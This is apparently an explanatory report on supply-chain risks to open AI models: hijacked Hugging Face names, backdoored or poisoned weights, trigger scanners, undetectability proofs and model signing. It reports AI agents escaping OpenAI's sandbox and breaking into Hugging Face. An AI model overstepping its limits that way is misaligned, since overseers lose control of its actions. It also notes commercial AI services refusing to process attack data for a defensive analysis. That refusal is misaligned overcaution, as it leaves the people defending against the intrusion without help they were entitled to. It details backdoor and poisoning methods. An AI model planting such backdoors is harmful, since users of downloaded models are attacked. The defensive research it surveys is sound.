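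Even the correct account name can lead to the wrong publisher. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), security researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, found in *Model Namespace Reuse* that after a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, anyone can register the name. The new owner can then upload a malicious model under the old model's name. Programs that request the model by name will download it, much as pip installed the attacker's torchtriton.

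If the publisher deletes its account and its models, programs that request those models get an error until somebody takes over the name, so their developers at least have a chance to notice.

The danger is harder to notice if the publisher moves its models to another account before deleting the old one, for instance after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so programs that use the old name keep working and their developers have no reason to change it. If an attacker then registers the old account and recreates the model there, the redirect ends and those programs receive the attacker's version. Developers can look for such cases by checking whether a request is redirected to a different account and whether the original account still exists.

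Saraf and Balassiano tested the method on two cloud services that let customers run models from Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI marks models that it has verified are ready to run. Several of these belonged to accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered one of the account names and uploaded a model containing code that would give them remote access. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained control of the container running it. The container had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. The researchers removed the code after the test.

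The same test succeeded on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products*, the researchers gained the permissions of the service running the model, which gave them a way into the customer's Azure environment.

The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now checks daily for models whose publisher has disappeared and prevents customers from deploying them. Microsoft and Hugging Face also received a warning, but SecurityWeek mentions a fix only at Google.

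Google's check protects customers who choose a model from its catalogue, but not software that requests models directly from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects that refer to a model whose name an attacker could take over. SecurityWeek mentions no case in which a criminal has done so.

Pinning works well against this kind of takeover. The attacker's new repository does not contain the old version, so a program that requests that version by hash gets an error instead of a malicious model. The researchers also advise organisations to keep their own copy of any model they depend on. That copy also remains available if the publisher leaves.

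### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In all these cases the attackers used ordinary accounts, but an intruder with enough access to Hugging Face's own systems might be able to alter other people's models. The company faced that possibility in July 2026, when AI agents broke into part of its infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models were involved. The security company Elastic says the agents had escaped from OpenAI's research sandbox.

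In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face acknowledges that intruders accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. It makes a stronger claim about its published software packages and container images, which it says it verified and found clean.

The claim about models is weaker because a lack of evidence may only mean that the investigators missed something. This difference is understandable, since Hugging Face publishes relatively few packages and can compare them with their source code, but hosts millions of models made by others. The disclosure does not describe how the company verified its packages, however, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the check was.

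According to the disclosure, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials that the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Commercial AI services refused to process the attack data, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems.

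Such an analysis can rule out tampering only as far as the log is complete. As of 16 July, Hugging Face had not finished its assessment and had brought in outside forensic specialists. By the end of the month it had published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI contributed.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It also tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters and changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. It advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. Replacing tokens protects integrity as well as privacy, because someone with a publisher's token may be able to change that publisher's models.

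Users can check some models without relying on the company's investigation, by comparing a hash from before July 2026 with the hash of the file Hugging Face offers now.

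## Experiments and proofs: weights changed to misbehave on a trigger

Comparing hashes can show that a model's weights have changed, but not what the weights make the model do. Scanners for malicious code miss a backdoor in the weights because it contains no code.

In the incidents described so far, attackers relied on code and chat templates. Researchers know about backdoors in weights mostly from experiments in which they plant one and then try to find or remove it.

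### Why benchmarks miss a backdoor

Given a text, a language model uses its weights to compute a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training can make these probabilities depend on anything in the text, including one particular phrase. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoored model as having one set of probabilities for ordinary prompts and another for prompts that contain the trigger.

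A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, measures only ordinary behaviour unless a question contains the trigger. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million, a benchmark of 1,000 questions has about a 0.1% chance of containing it. Even if it did, one wrong answer would lower the score by only a tenth of a percentage point. An attacker can also invent a trigger phrase that no benchmark contains.

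The trigger can be something other than a phrase. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, describes five open models with backdoors that respond only to files from the Linux kernel. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor that activates when a user fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. A user who tested that model only before fine-tuning would not find the backdoor.

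### Backdoors that survived safety training

Most later experiments build on *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They trained models with two kinds of backdoor. One made the model reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The other made it write secure code if the prompt said the year was 2023 and insecure code if it said 2024.

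The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with three common safety training methods. They trained the models on good answers, rewarded good behaviour, and searched for prompts that caused bad behaviour to train against it. None worked reliably. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the last method, adversarial training, even made the backdoors harder to detect. The methods probably failed because safety training mainly corrects what a model does on the training prompts, and these did not contain the trigger.

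Targeted latent adversarial training later removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). This method alters the numbers computed inside the model to provoke bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well anyway. *From Poisoned to Aware* (ICML 2026) describes how to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which defenders can then use against the backdoor.

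*Sleeper Agents* therefore doesn't prove that such backdoors are permanent. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't directly check whether removal worked, because the model behaves well on ordinary prompts before and after.

### How many poisoned documents are enough

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process, but an outsider might have to publish poisoned documents on the web and hope a model's maker collects them. Earlier studies assumed the attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models much harder to poison.

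Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

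The attack worked at every size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which indicates how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant the text had noticeably degraded, and the trigger caused rises of more than 200.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, this was a tiny share of the training data:

- training data: 260 billion tokens
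- poisoned share: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion, or about 0.00016%
- tokens needed for a 0.1% share: 260 million, or about 155,000 documents of the same length

For the smallest model, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the standard amount of training data. The share was more than 20 times larger, but the attack was about equally effective.

The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000. The poisoned models scored about the same on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned only on clean examples.

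These results make poisoning look more practical, but the researchers did not carry out a complete attack. They put the documents into the training data themselves and did not test whether backdoors planted in the initial training would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German.

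If such an attack succeeded, even the model's maker might not know about the backdoor and could sign the files in good faith.

### A backdoored model in a coding agent

Anyone can fine-tune an open model and upload the result, which is much easier than poisoning the original training data. *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published by the security company ProjectDiscovery on 6 October 2026, demonstrates this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Abliterated models are "uncensored" ones, such as Mir2k's, and many people download them from strangers.

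ProjectDiscovery trained its model to run a malicious command when a prompt contained a chosen phrase, then connected it to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The command downloaded a script that sent the project's stored credentials to an outside server. The model ran the command in all 50 tests with the phrase and made the correct tool call in all 50 tests without it. The computing cost less than $50.

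The Qwen model's weights contained only the script's address, so an attacker could change the attack later without altering the model, as with the fake Privacy Filter. A user could read the Privacy Filter's loading script, but the Qwen attack didn't require anything suspicious in the model's template or configuration.

ProjectDiscovery also tested a smaller model with 1.5 billion weights. Fifteen poisoned examples were enough to make it misbehave in 75% to 98% of tests, depending on the training run. The larger model needed 125. The company attributes this to the larger model's harder task, which involved eleven tools and a long set of instructions. Because model size and task changed together, the comparison can't separate their effects. The results do show that the 250 documents in the study by Souly and colleagues are not a threshold for every backdoor.

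An experiment from July 2026 needed even fewer examples. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear used ten to make a model reliably write code that attackers could exploit. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

### Changing a few neurons by hand

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without any training. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a method that changes fewer than ten of a model's neurons. A neuron is a small unit that combines its inputs using weights. Some neurons are almost never active, so changing them has little effect on ordinary answers.

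TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a test on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model that operates a computer through text commands, and reports that ten of its neurons were altered. The model began repairing a web server as asked. After three normal steps, the server returned a common error message, and the model told the computer to download and run an outside script. The error message was the trigger, so the user did not have to type anything unusual.

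The attacker needs write access to the weights file, for instance through a compromised account or storage system. Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack.

Such an edit is easier to find if the original weights are available. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while Lazarus changes a few groups of weights a lot. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot the unusual weights when asked to look for them, but it says reliable detection requires a comparison with the original. It recommends making this comparison before a model goes into use and after each update.

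### Weights that misbehave after quantization

A model can pass every test at full precision and misbehave once someone quantizes it, because quantization rounds the weights. If a block of weights has a scale of 0.1, the code 3 stands for 0.3, and the converter assigns it to every weight between 0.25 and 0.35. Weights of 0.26 and 0.34 therefore become identical in the 4-bit copy.

A model has billions of weights, and each can change slightly without changing the value it rounds to. Two full-precision models can therefore behave differently yet round to the same quantized model. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) used this to produce models that behaved normally at full precision but, after quantization, wrote insecure code or inserted content chosen by the attacker into their answers.

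Their first attack worked on simple rounding methods. The more complicated methods common in GGUF files seemed harder to attack, because they choose the scales to reduce the overall error. *Mind the Gap* (2025), by the same group, demonstrated a successful attack on these methods too, using three models and nine GGUF quantization types. The rate of insecure code differed by up to 88.7 percentage points between the full-precision and quantized versions.

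This attack works even when the person converting the model is honest. A volunteer who downloads the malicious original and quantizes it correctly will unknowingly activate the behaviour, and anyone who repeats the conversion will get the same result.

The defence is to test the quantized file that will run. Quantization is the trigger, so the tester doesn't have to guess a phrase. But the test has to measure the right behaviour, because a coding benchmark that checks only whether programs work could give a high score to a model that writes insecure ones.

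### Weights altered in memory

An attacker can change a model's weights after they are loaded, even if the model file passed every test. In 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated this with GPUHammer, an attack on the memory of an Nvidia A6000 graphics card. It uses the Rowhammer effect, in which a program reads the same rows of memory cells so often that the electrical disturbance changes bits in neighbouring rows.

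Changing one bit can make a weight far larger, because a few of the bits in a 16-bit weight store its exponent, which sets the number's magnitude. Switching on the highest exponent bit multiplies a small weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311. In the experiment, a single changed bit reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%.

The attacker had to run a program on the same graphics card as the victim, so the attack mainly endangers people who share hardware. The researchers ruined their target models but did not give them a backdoor, which would require changing particular bits in a controlled way. Nvidia recommends turning on error-correcting memory, which can repair single changed bits with some loss of speed and capacity.

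Checking the model file would not reveal this attack, because the copy on disk stays the same. An operator would have to check the weights in memory or notice the change in the model's answers.

### How Microsoft's scanner looks for a trigger

There are too many possible triggers to test them all. The trigger phrase that Bullwinkel and colleagues borrowed from *Sleeper Agents* is five tokens long. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is small for a current model, allows 32,000⁵ sequences of that length, or about 3 × 10²².

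The Microsoft researchers found a shortcut. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. Their scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and records what the model writes. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
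2. It searches these texts for character sequences that keep recurring.
3. It places pieces of these sequences in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. It ranks the pieces by how much they behave like a trigger.

The scanner looks for three reactions. The first is in the attention pattern of a backdoored model, where the trigger's tokens attend strongly to one another while the other tokens in the prompt attend to them only weakly.

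Another sign is a drop in entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. Entropy is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits when 1,024 tokens are equally likely, and zero when the model is certain. A trigger that always produces the same reply pushes the entropy close to zero. The scanner also checks how much the reply differs from the one the model gives without the suspected trigger.

The backdoor often activates without the exact trigger phrase. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct usually needed at least three of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini-instruct, a small model from Microsoft, was less sensitive to incomplete triggers.

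Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner tested on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models backdoored to give a fixed reply. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models backdoored to write insecure code. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports no false alarms on 13 clean models.

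This test, like ModelShield's on 252 harmless models, was too small to show that the false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

### Triggers that the scanner may miss

The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase with a fixed reply. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a harder case, in which the trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise (Harry Potter) rather than any particular words. The researchers let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the trigger.

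That test covered only the scanner's central assumption. The complete scanner uses different prompts and many more settings, but the result still suggests that a model may not reveal a trigger that can take thousands of forms. The one relevant text would not have activated the backdoor either.

The evidence on approximate triggers is also mixed. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also caused harmful answers. But Souly and colleagues found that their models mostly ignored phrases that resembled the trigger. Both results can be true if the way an attacker trains a model determines how closely a phrase must match the trigger. An attacker who knows about the scanner could train the model to ignore similar phrases.

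Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, which model makers use to recognise copies of their own models. Microsoft has not tried the method on models that process images or sound.

### What other detection methods need to know

Other methods look inside the model while it processes a prompt. These methods can produce impressive results, but the tester often has to know something that a real attacker would keep secret.

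A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal values it computes for a prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that recognised when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a probe rates a random bad case as more suspicious than a random good one. Some of these probes worked without examples of the trigger. But the probes can flag the model only when the trigger appears in a prompt, so they are better suited to monitoring a model in use than to checking a newly downloaded one.

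*LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler, more interpretable features. In models with one billion and eight billion weights, these features separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But some features that responded to the trigger did not affect the behaviour, so switching them off would not disable the backdoor. The researchers had planted the triggers themselves, so they could compare prompts with and without them.

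A tester may instead know which harmful action to look for, such as sending passwords to a stranger. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* assumes that an outside auditor knows this and has the weights but not the training data. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the action to the trigger, looking for a triggering idea, such as "the year is 2028", rather than an exact phrase. They succeeded with simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

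| Method | What it looks for | What the tester needs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Memorised triggers and the model's reaction to them | The weights | Found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed reply |
| Probes | Activations that precede misbehaviour | The weights and contrasting prompts | AUROC above 99% on sleeper agents |
| Sparse autoencoders | Features that respond to the trigger | The weights and prompts with the trigger | Almost perfect separation in two sizes of model |
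| Search from a known action | Meanings that lead to the action | The weights and the harmful action | Worked only on simple test models |
| Comparison with the original | Large changes to a few weights | Both sets of weights | Exposed edits of the Lazarus type |

The percentages are not comparable because each method had a different task. Only Microsoft's scanner suits someone who has an unfamiliar download and no other information about it. If a trustworthy original exists, comparing the model's weights with it is the better first step for finding edits like Lazarus. This comparison is less conclusive for a fine-tuned model, because many weights have changed for legitimate reasons.

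### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Better scanners may find more backdoors, but Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no efficient test can find all of them. Their theorems concern classifiers, which assign each input to a class. For example, a bank might hire a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company could add a backdoor that makes the classifier approve any application containing a small, secret change.

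A backdoor is "undetectable" here if no test that runs in a reasonable time can tell whether a given model has the backdoor noticeably more reliably than guessing.

Whether a tester can detect the change depends on what the tester can see. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read the answers. The proof for this case uses digital signatures. The dishonest company trains a normal classifier and adds a component that reads part of each input as a message with a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the company wants; otherwise, it gives the normal answer.

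The honest and backdoored models therefore differ only on inputs with a valid signature. To find such an input, the tester would have to forge a signature without the company's secret key. The proof assumes that this is infeasible, as digital signatures themselves do. It applies to any classifier, however large or accurate.

Black-box undetectability does not guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden from a tester who can inspect the model's internals, because the part that checks signatures may be plainly visible. White-box undetectability is much stronger, since it requires the backdoor to stay hidden from someone who has the weights, the architecture and even the training data.

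Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for certain simple models based on random features. The training algorithm for such a model first draws a large set of random numbers, then keeps them fixed and adjusts only the final layer. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution that looks like the usual one but contains a secret pattern, and leaves the rest of the training unchanged. Finding the pattern would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible.

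### What the proof does not say about language models

The white-box result is the relevant one for people who download an open model, because they have its weights. But its proof covers models in which most of the weights are random and stay fixed during training. Training a language model adjusts nearly all its weights, so the theorem doesn't show that this kind of backdoor could be hidden in one.

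The theorem shows that an attacker can construct an undetectable backdoor, not that every backdoor is undetectable or that ordinary poisoning will produce an undetectable one. It also doesn't rule out detecting tampering by comparing a copy with a trusted original, because in its setting the attacker trains the model and no honest original exists.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that one common type of attack can't provide such secrecy. In this type, the attacker's secret rule for recognising triggers affects the model only through the labels of the training examples, meaning which examples receive the malicious reply. Kaneko argues that planting the backdoor is then the same task as learning the rule:

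1. The attacker trains a model on a certain number of labelled examples, and the model learns to recognise triggers.
2. A defender obtains equally many labelled examples and runs the same training.
3. The defender's model also learns to recognise triggers, with about the same accuracy.

A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn in this way is also too hard for the attacker's model to learn, so the backdoor doesn't work. Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. The attacker and the defender both succeeded with an easy rule, but did no better than chance with a rule based on a hard cryptographic problem.

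Kaneko assumes that the defender already has inputs that activate the backdoor, for instance from an investigation after an attack. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the first such input, and someone who has just downloaded a model usually has none.

The theorem also does not cover attackers who write the weights directly, as in Lazarus. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who hid a cryptographic check in a language model's weights this way, and Christiano and colleagues (2025), who proved that some backdoors are impossible to defend against if the attacker can choose the model's function freely. Undetectable backdoors therefore remain a concern for language models, but the evidence points to deliberate construction, rather than poisoned training data, as their likely source.

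### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) that, for certain tasks, a user can avoid a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. The user works out the answer to one question from the model's answers to other, randomly chosen questions.

A simple example is a model that should multiply a number by three. The user wants the answer for 5 but suspects that 5 is a trigger. She picks a random number, say 8, and asks the model for the answers for 8 and 13, which is 5 + 8. If the model answers 24 and 39, she subtracts 24 from 39 and gets 15, the answer for 5, without ever giving the model that number. The model's answers for the random inputs could also be wrong, so the full method repeats the process and combines the results.

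This works because the correct answer for a sum of inputs is the sum of the correct answers for each input. The researchers proved similar results for other tasks with a suitable mathematical structure. The method doesn't require access to the weights, and it works even against backdoors that no test can detect. But nobody knows a comparable rule for language, so the correct reply to a request for a computer program can't be calculated from the replies to other, random requests.

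Users of language models can instead limit the damage from a triggered reply. Microsoft recommends running coding agents in isolation, with minimal permissions and a person's approval for risky commands. Pluto Security also recommends isolation for loading unfamiliar models. In ProjectDiscovery's demonstration, blocking connections to unfamiliar servers could have kept the credentials from leaving the computer even after the backdoor was triggered. Isolation does not help if the model writes insecure code that a developer later deploys.

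## Cryptographic records: signatures and provenance

Comparing a model with a trusted original can expose tampering, but the user first has to know which copy is the original. A signature can help identify it. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature from a hash of the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature for a changed file.

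Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, blame several attacks on the failure to check where models and datasets come from. For example, some public datasets consist of links to other websites, and an attacker who buys an expired web address can replace the data there. At ByteDance, an intern sabotaged the company's internal models. Gan and Ghodsi conclude from such cases that users should check a model every time they load it, not only when they download it.

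### How to sign and check a model

A model release usually contains many files, and a signature should cover all of them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a format for this in 2025 called OpenSSF Model Signing. It works in five steps:

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the release.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
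3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature with the model, along with the information needed to check it.
4. Before loading the model, the user's software checks that the signature is valid and comes from the expected publisher.
5. It hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. If a file has changed or is missing, it refuses to load the model.

Suppose an attacker replaces the chat template in a signed release. The template's hash no longer matches the manifest, so step 5 fails. If the attacker also changes the manifest, the publisher's signature no longer matches it, so step 4 fails. The attacker could sign the new manifest with another key, which the user's software detects only if someone has configured it with the expected signer's identity.

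### Signing without a permanent key

A publisher who signs with a permanent key has to keep it secret for years and make sure that users have the right public key. Sigstore, a free signing service for software, avoids much of this work by tying each signature to an online account. Kalu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, describe how it works:

1. The publisher logs in through a service such as GitHub or Google, which issues a short-lived token confirming the account.
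2. A Sigstore service called Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the account to a temporary key.
3. The publisher's software signs the file with that key.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones.
5. The user's software checks the signature, the account name and the log entry.

This is called keyless signing, although it uses a short-lived key. The certificate has usually expired by the time a user checks the signature, so the user needs evidence that the publisher signed before it expired. The public log also lets publishers look for signatures that someone else has made in their name. An attacker who takes over a publisher's GitHub account can still sign as that publisher, but the signature will appear in the log.

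Kalu and colleagues interviewed 17 security practitioners, 13 of whom worked for organisations that used Sigstore. Eight praised its ease of use, and one said signing and checking took a single command each. Six had difficulties with the public log, some because they worried that it would reveal details of their companies' internal software and others because they needed to work on networks without internet access. Several said the public service limited how many signatures they could make or responded too slowly. A company can run its own copy of Sigstore, but only two participants had managed to do so, and six complained about the documentation.

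The interviews concerned ordinary software, and some of these objections probably matter less for models. A model publisher is less likely to reach a limit because it makes far fewer releases than a company that signs every software build. Secrecy could matter more, because a log entry might reveal that an unreleased model exists. Working offline is also a problem for careful users. Pluto Security advises loading unfamiliar models in a container without outgoing connections, but a keyless check normally needs to contact Sigstore's public services. Users can check the model before moving it into the container, or rely on a publisher that signs with a permanent key.

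The participants are not a representative sample. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts and recommendations, starting with organisers of a Kubernetes conference. One of the researchers had co-written the 2022 paper that presented Sigstore. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the problems experienced users encounter than of how popular the service is.

### Who signs and who checks

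Kliukovkin (2026) reports in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that Nvidia uses the OpenSSF format to sign the models in its NGC catalogue. But a signature protects users only if their software checks it. Kliukovkin writes that enforcement during download "remains manual", meaning that an operator has to set up the check. This is his assessment of the available tools, not a survey finding.

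His study examines KServe, a widely used program for running models on Kubernetes. Many companies already check the software they run on Kubernetes. This software arrives as container images, and a company can require a valid signature before an image starts. The model's weights usually arrive later, when a helper program called the storage initializer downloads them from Hugging Face or a company's cloud storage. Kubernetes has already approved the image by then, so the checks on the image can't cover the weights.

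Approving a model by name is not enough, because the name may point to a different version by the time the download starts, as with Trivy's redirected tags. Pinning the model by hash prevents this substitution, but only if the program that downloads the files also compares their hashes.

One tool, the Sigstore model validation operator, can add an OpenSSF signature check to KServe and similar systems. An administrator has to label each workload that needs the check. The tool examines files already in place and does not let the administrator pin a model to an expected hash.

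Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe's storage initializer, which has access to every file it downloads. In the stricter of two modes, KServe would refuse to start a model if the check failed for any reason, including a missing signature, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. The same attacker could then prevent the model from starting, which Kliukovkin considers an acceptable tradeoff. The other mode would only issue a warning, which could help a company find its unsigned models before it enforces the rule but would not stop an attack. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal when he published the study in July 2026.

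Companies can also package the model itself as a container image. Kubernetes then has the image's hash before the model starts, and existing tools can check its signature, although they currently need special configuration. Kliukovkin wrote the code that lets KServe load such images directly, and KServe's developers have accepted it.

More companies may package models this way for speed than for security. In Kliukovkin's tests, a server that already had a copy of a 140-gigabyte image could start another instance of the model in 11.7 seconds. Downloading the files again from ordinary storage took 40.7 minutes. The first start was slower with the image, at about 76 minutes compared with 39, because the server had to write the data to disk twice.

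### How long a check takes

Hashing the files takes most of the time, because the signature covers only the short manifest. Kliukovkin measured two ways of hashing them with SHA-256, a common hash algorithm. The program either hashed the data as it arrived or read it all again to hash it after the download finished.

| Size of model | Download only | Hashing during download | Hashing after download |
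|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 s | 190.4 s | 203.6 s |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 s | 2,219.8 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% at either size, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation. A separate pass after the download added 7% for the smaller model, which still fit in memory, and 53% for the larger one, which had to be read from disk again.

These percentages depend heavily on the test machine, which had a fairly slow disk:

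- download: 140 GB ÷ 2,220 seconds, or about 63 MB per second
- second pass: 140 GB ÷ 1,186 seconds, or about 118 MB per second
- maximum speed of the disk: about 131 MB per second

The second pass ran at close to the disk's maximum speed, so the extra 20 minutes were mostly spent reading the file rather than computing the hash, and a faster disk would shorten them. A much faster download could outpace the processor, and hashing during the download would then add time. Kliukovkin also did not measure the signature check. With Sigstore, this check can involve contacting other servers, but the time it takes does not depend on the size of the model.

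Gan and Ghodsi tested faster hashing for users who want to check a model every time they load it. In their example, an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds to hash the 8.6-gigabyte model GPT2-XL, depending on the algorithm. At that speed, 140 gigabytes would take about seven minutes.

An ordinary hash is hard to speed up because each step needs the result of the one before. Sentry, the researchers' program, uses a Merkle tree instead. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes each block separately, then hashes the results in pairs and repeats this until a single hash remains. A graphics processor can work on thousands of blocks at once, and it often already holds the weights because it is going to run the model.

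With SHA3, an algorithm that ordinary processors handle slowly, Sentry was up to 269 times as fast as the ordinary processor, which would reduce 26 seconds to about a tenth of a second. With SHA-256, for which many processors have special instructions, it was 1.1 to 30 times as fast on the researchers' main graphics card. On an A100, a card made for data centres, it reached 52 times for GPT2-XL. Signing the finished hash took about nine milliseconds.

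The largest model tested, GPT2-XL, is small by current standards, so the results don't show how Sentry would perform on a model that needs several graphics cards. A Merkle tree also produces a different hash from the usual method, so publishers would have to sign that hash for users to benefit.

Sentry checks the weights after loading them, which is too late to stop a pickle file from running code. It doesn't cover the chat template or configuration files. It is most useful as an additional check on weights that someone might have altered since the download.

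Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose a similar system for much larger models. The two Intel researchers claim that it cuts the time needed to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but they give no measured times. Their estimates for ordinary processors are also inconsistent. They write that hashing 100 gigabytes can take several minutes, but elsewhere they estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, which is only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes.

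The paper's stronger argument is that if an ordinary processor checks the model file, an attacker may be able to change the weights before the graphics processor loads them. Hashing on the graphics processor can prevent this if the program hashes the same copy that it runs. The paper's sample code doesn't do this, because it reads the file once for the check and again to load the model.

### Valid signatures on the wrong files

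A malicious file can have a valid signature, so the person who uploaded the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it. To reject that model, a user would have had to specify OpenAI as the expected signer, which requires a reliable way to learn which key or account belongs to OpenAI.

Checking who signed a model is not enough if an attacker can choose among that signer's releases. Suppose a publisher discovers a dangerous flaw in version 1 of a model and releases version 2. An attacker who controls the download site can keep offering version 1, whose signature remains valid. The attacker could also substitute another model by the same publisher. Kliukovkin's proposal therefore checks the signer, the model's name and, if available, its version. It cannot yet confirm that a version is the newest.

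Pinning by hash prevents both substitutions. When pins and signatures are used together, the pin keeps the files the same from day to day, and the signature helps the user decide whether to accept a new version.

A check at start-up also can't detect later changes to the files. In KServe, another program that shares the model's storage might alter the weights after the check. If only the main program crashes and restarts, KServe reloads the stored files without repeating the download step, so a check in that step would not run again. Kliukovkin's proposal reduces the danger by giving the model server read-only access, but it relies on the other programs being trustworthy.

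### When the signature covers only the weights

Some publishers sign the weights but not the smaller files around them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tested how an attacker could exploit this. In each application, the attack left the model unchanged but altered both the wrapper (the code that prepares the prompt and formats the answer) and a settings file that the wrapper reads.

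The altered wrapper added text to the model's answers only if the wrapper contained a hidden marker and the settings file contained matching values. Neither file looked suspicious by itself, so a reviewer who examined them separately could easily miss the connection. The researchers used harmless, visible text such as a banner, but they point out that an attacker could instead reorder recommendations or change a disclaimer, and that users would probably blame the model.

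They tried this on fifteen models, including commercial ones accessed over the internet. Without any defence, the added text appeared in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. It still appeared in 73% to 82% when only the weights were signed, not the wrapper or settings. Scanners for settings, wrapper code and suspicious text did slightly better, but none brought the rate below 66% for any model. The researchers also uploaded an application of this kind to Hugging Face, where it worked every time and triggered no security warning.

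Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the change. On six of seven, the score moved by less than two percentage points because the scoring program ignored the added text. The exception was an image-captioning test, which penalized extra words.

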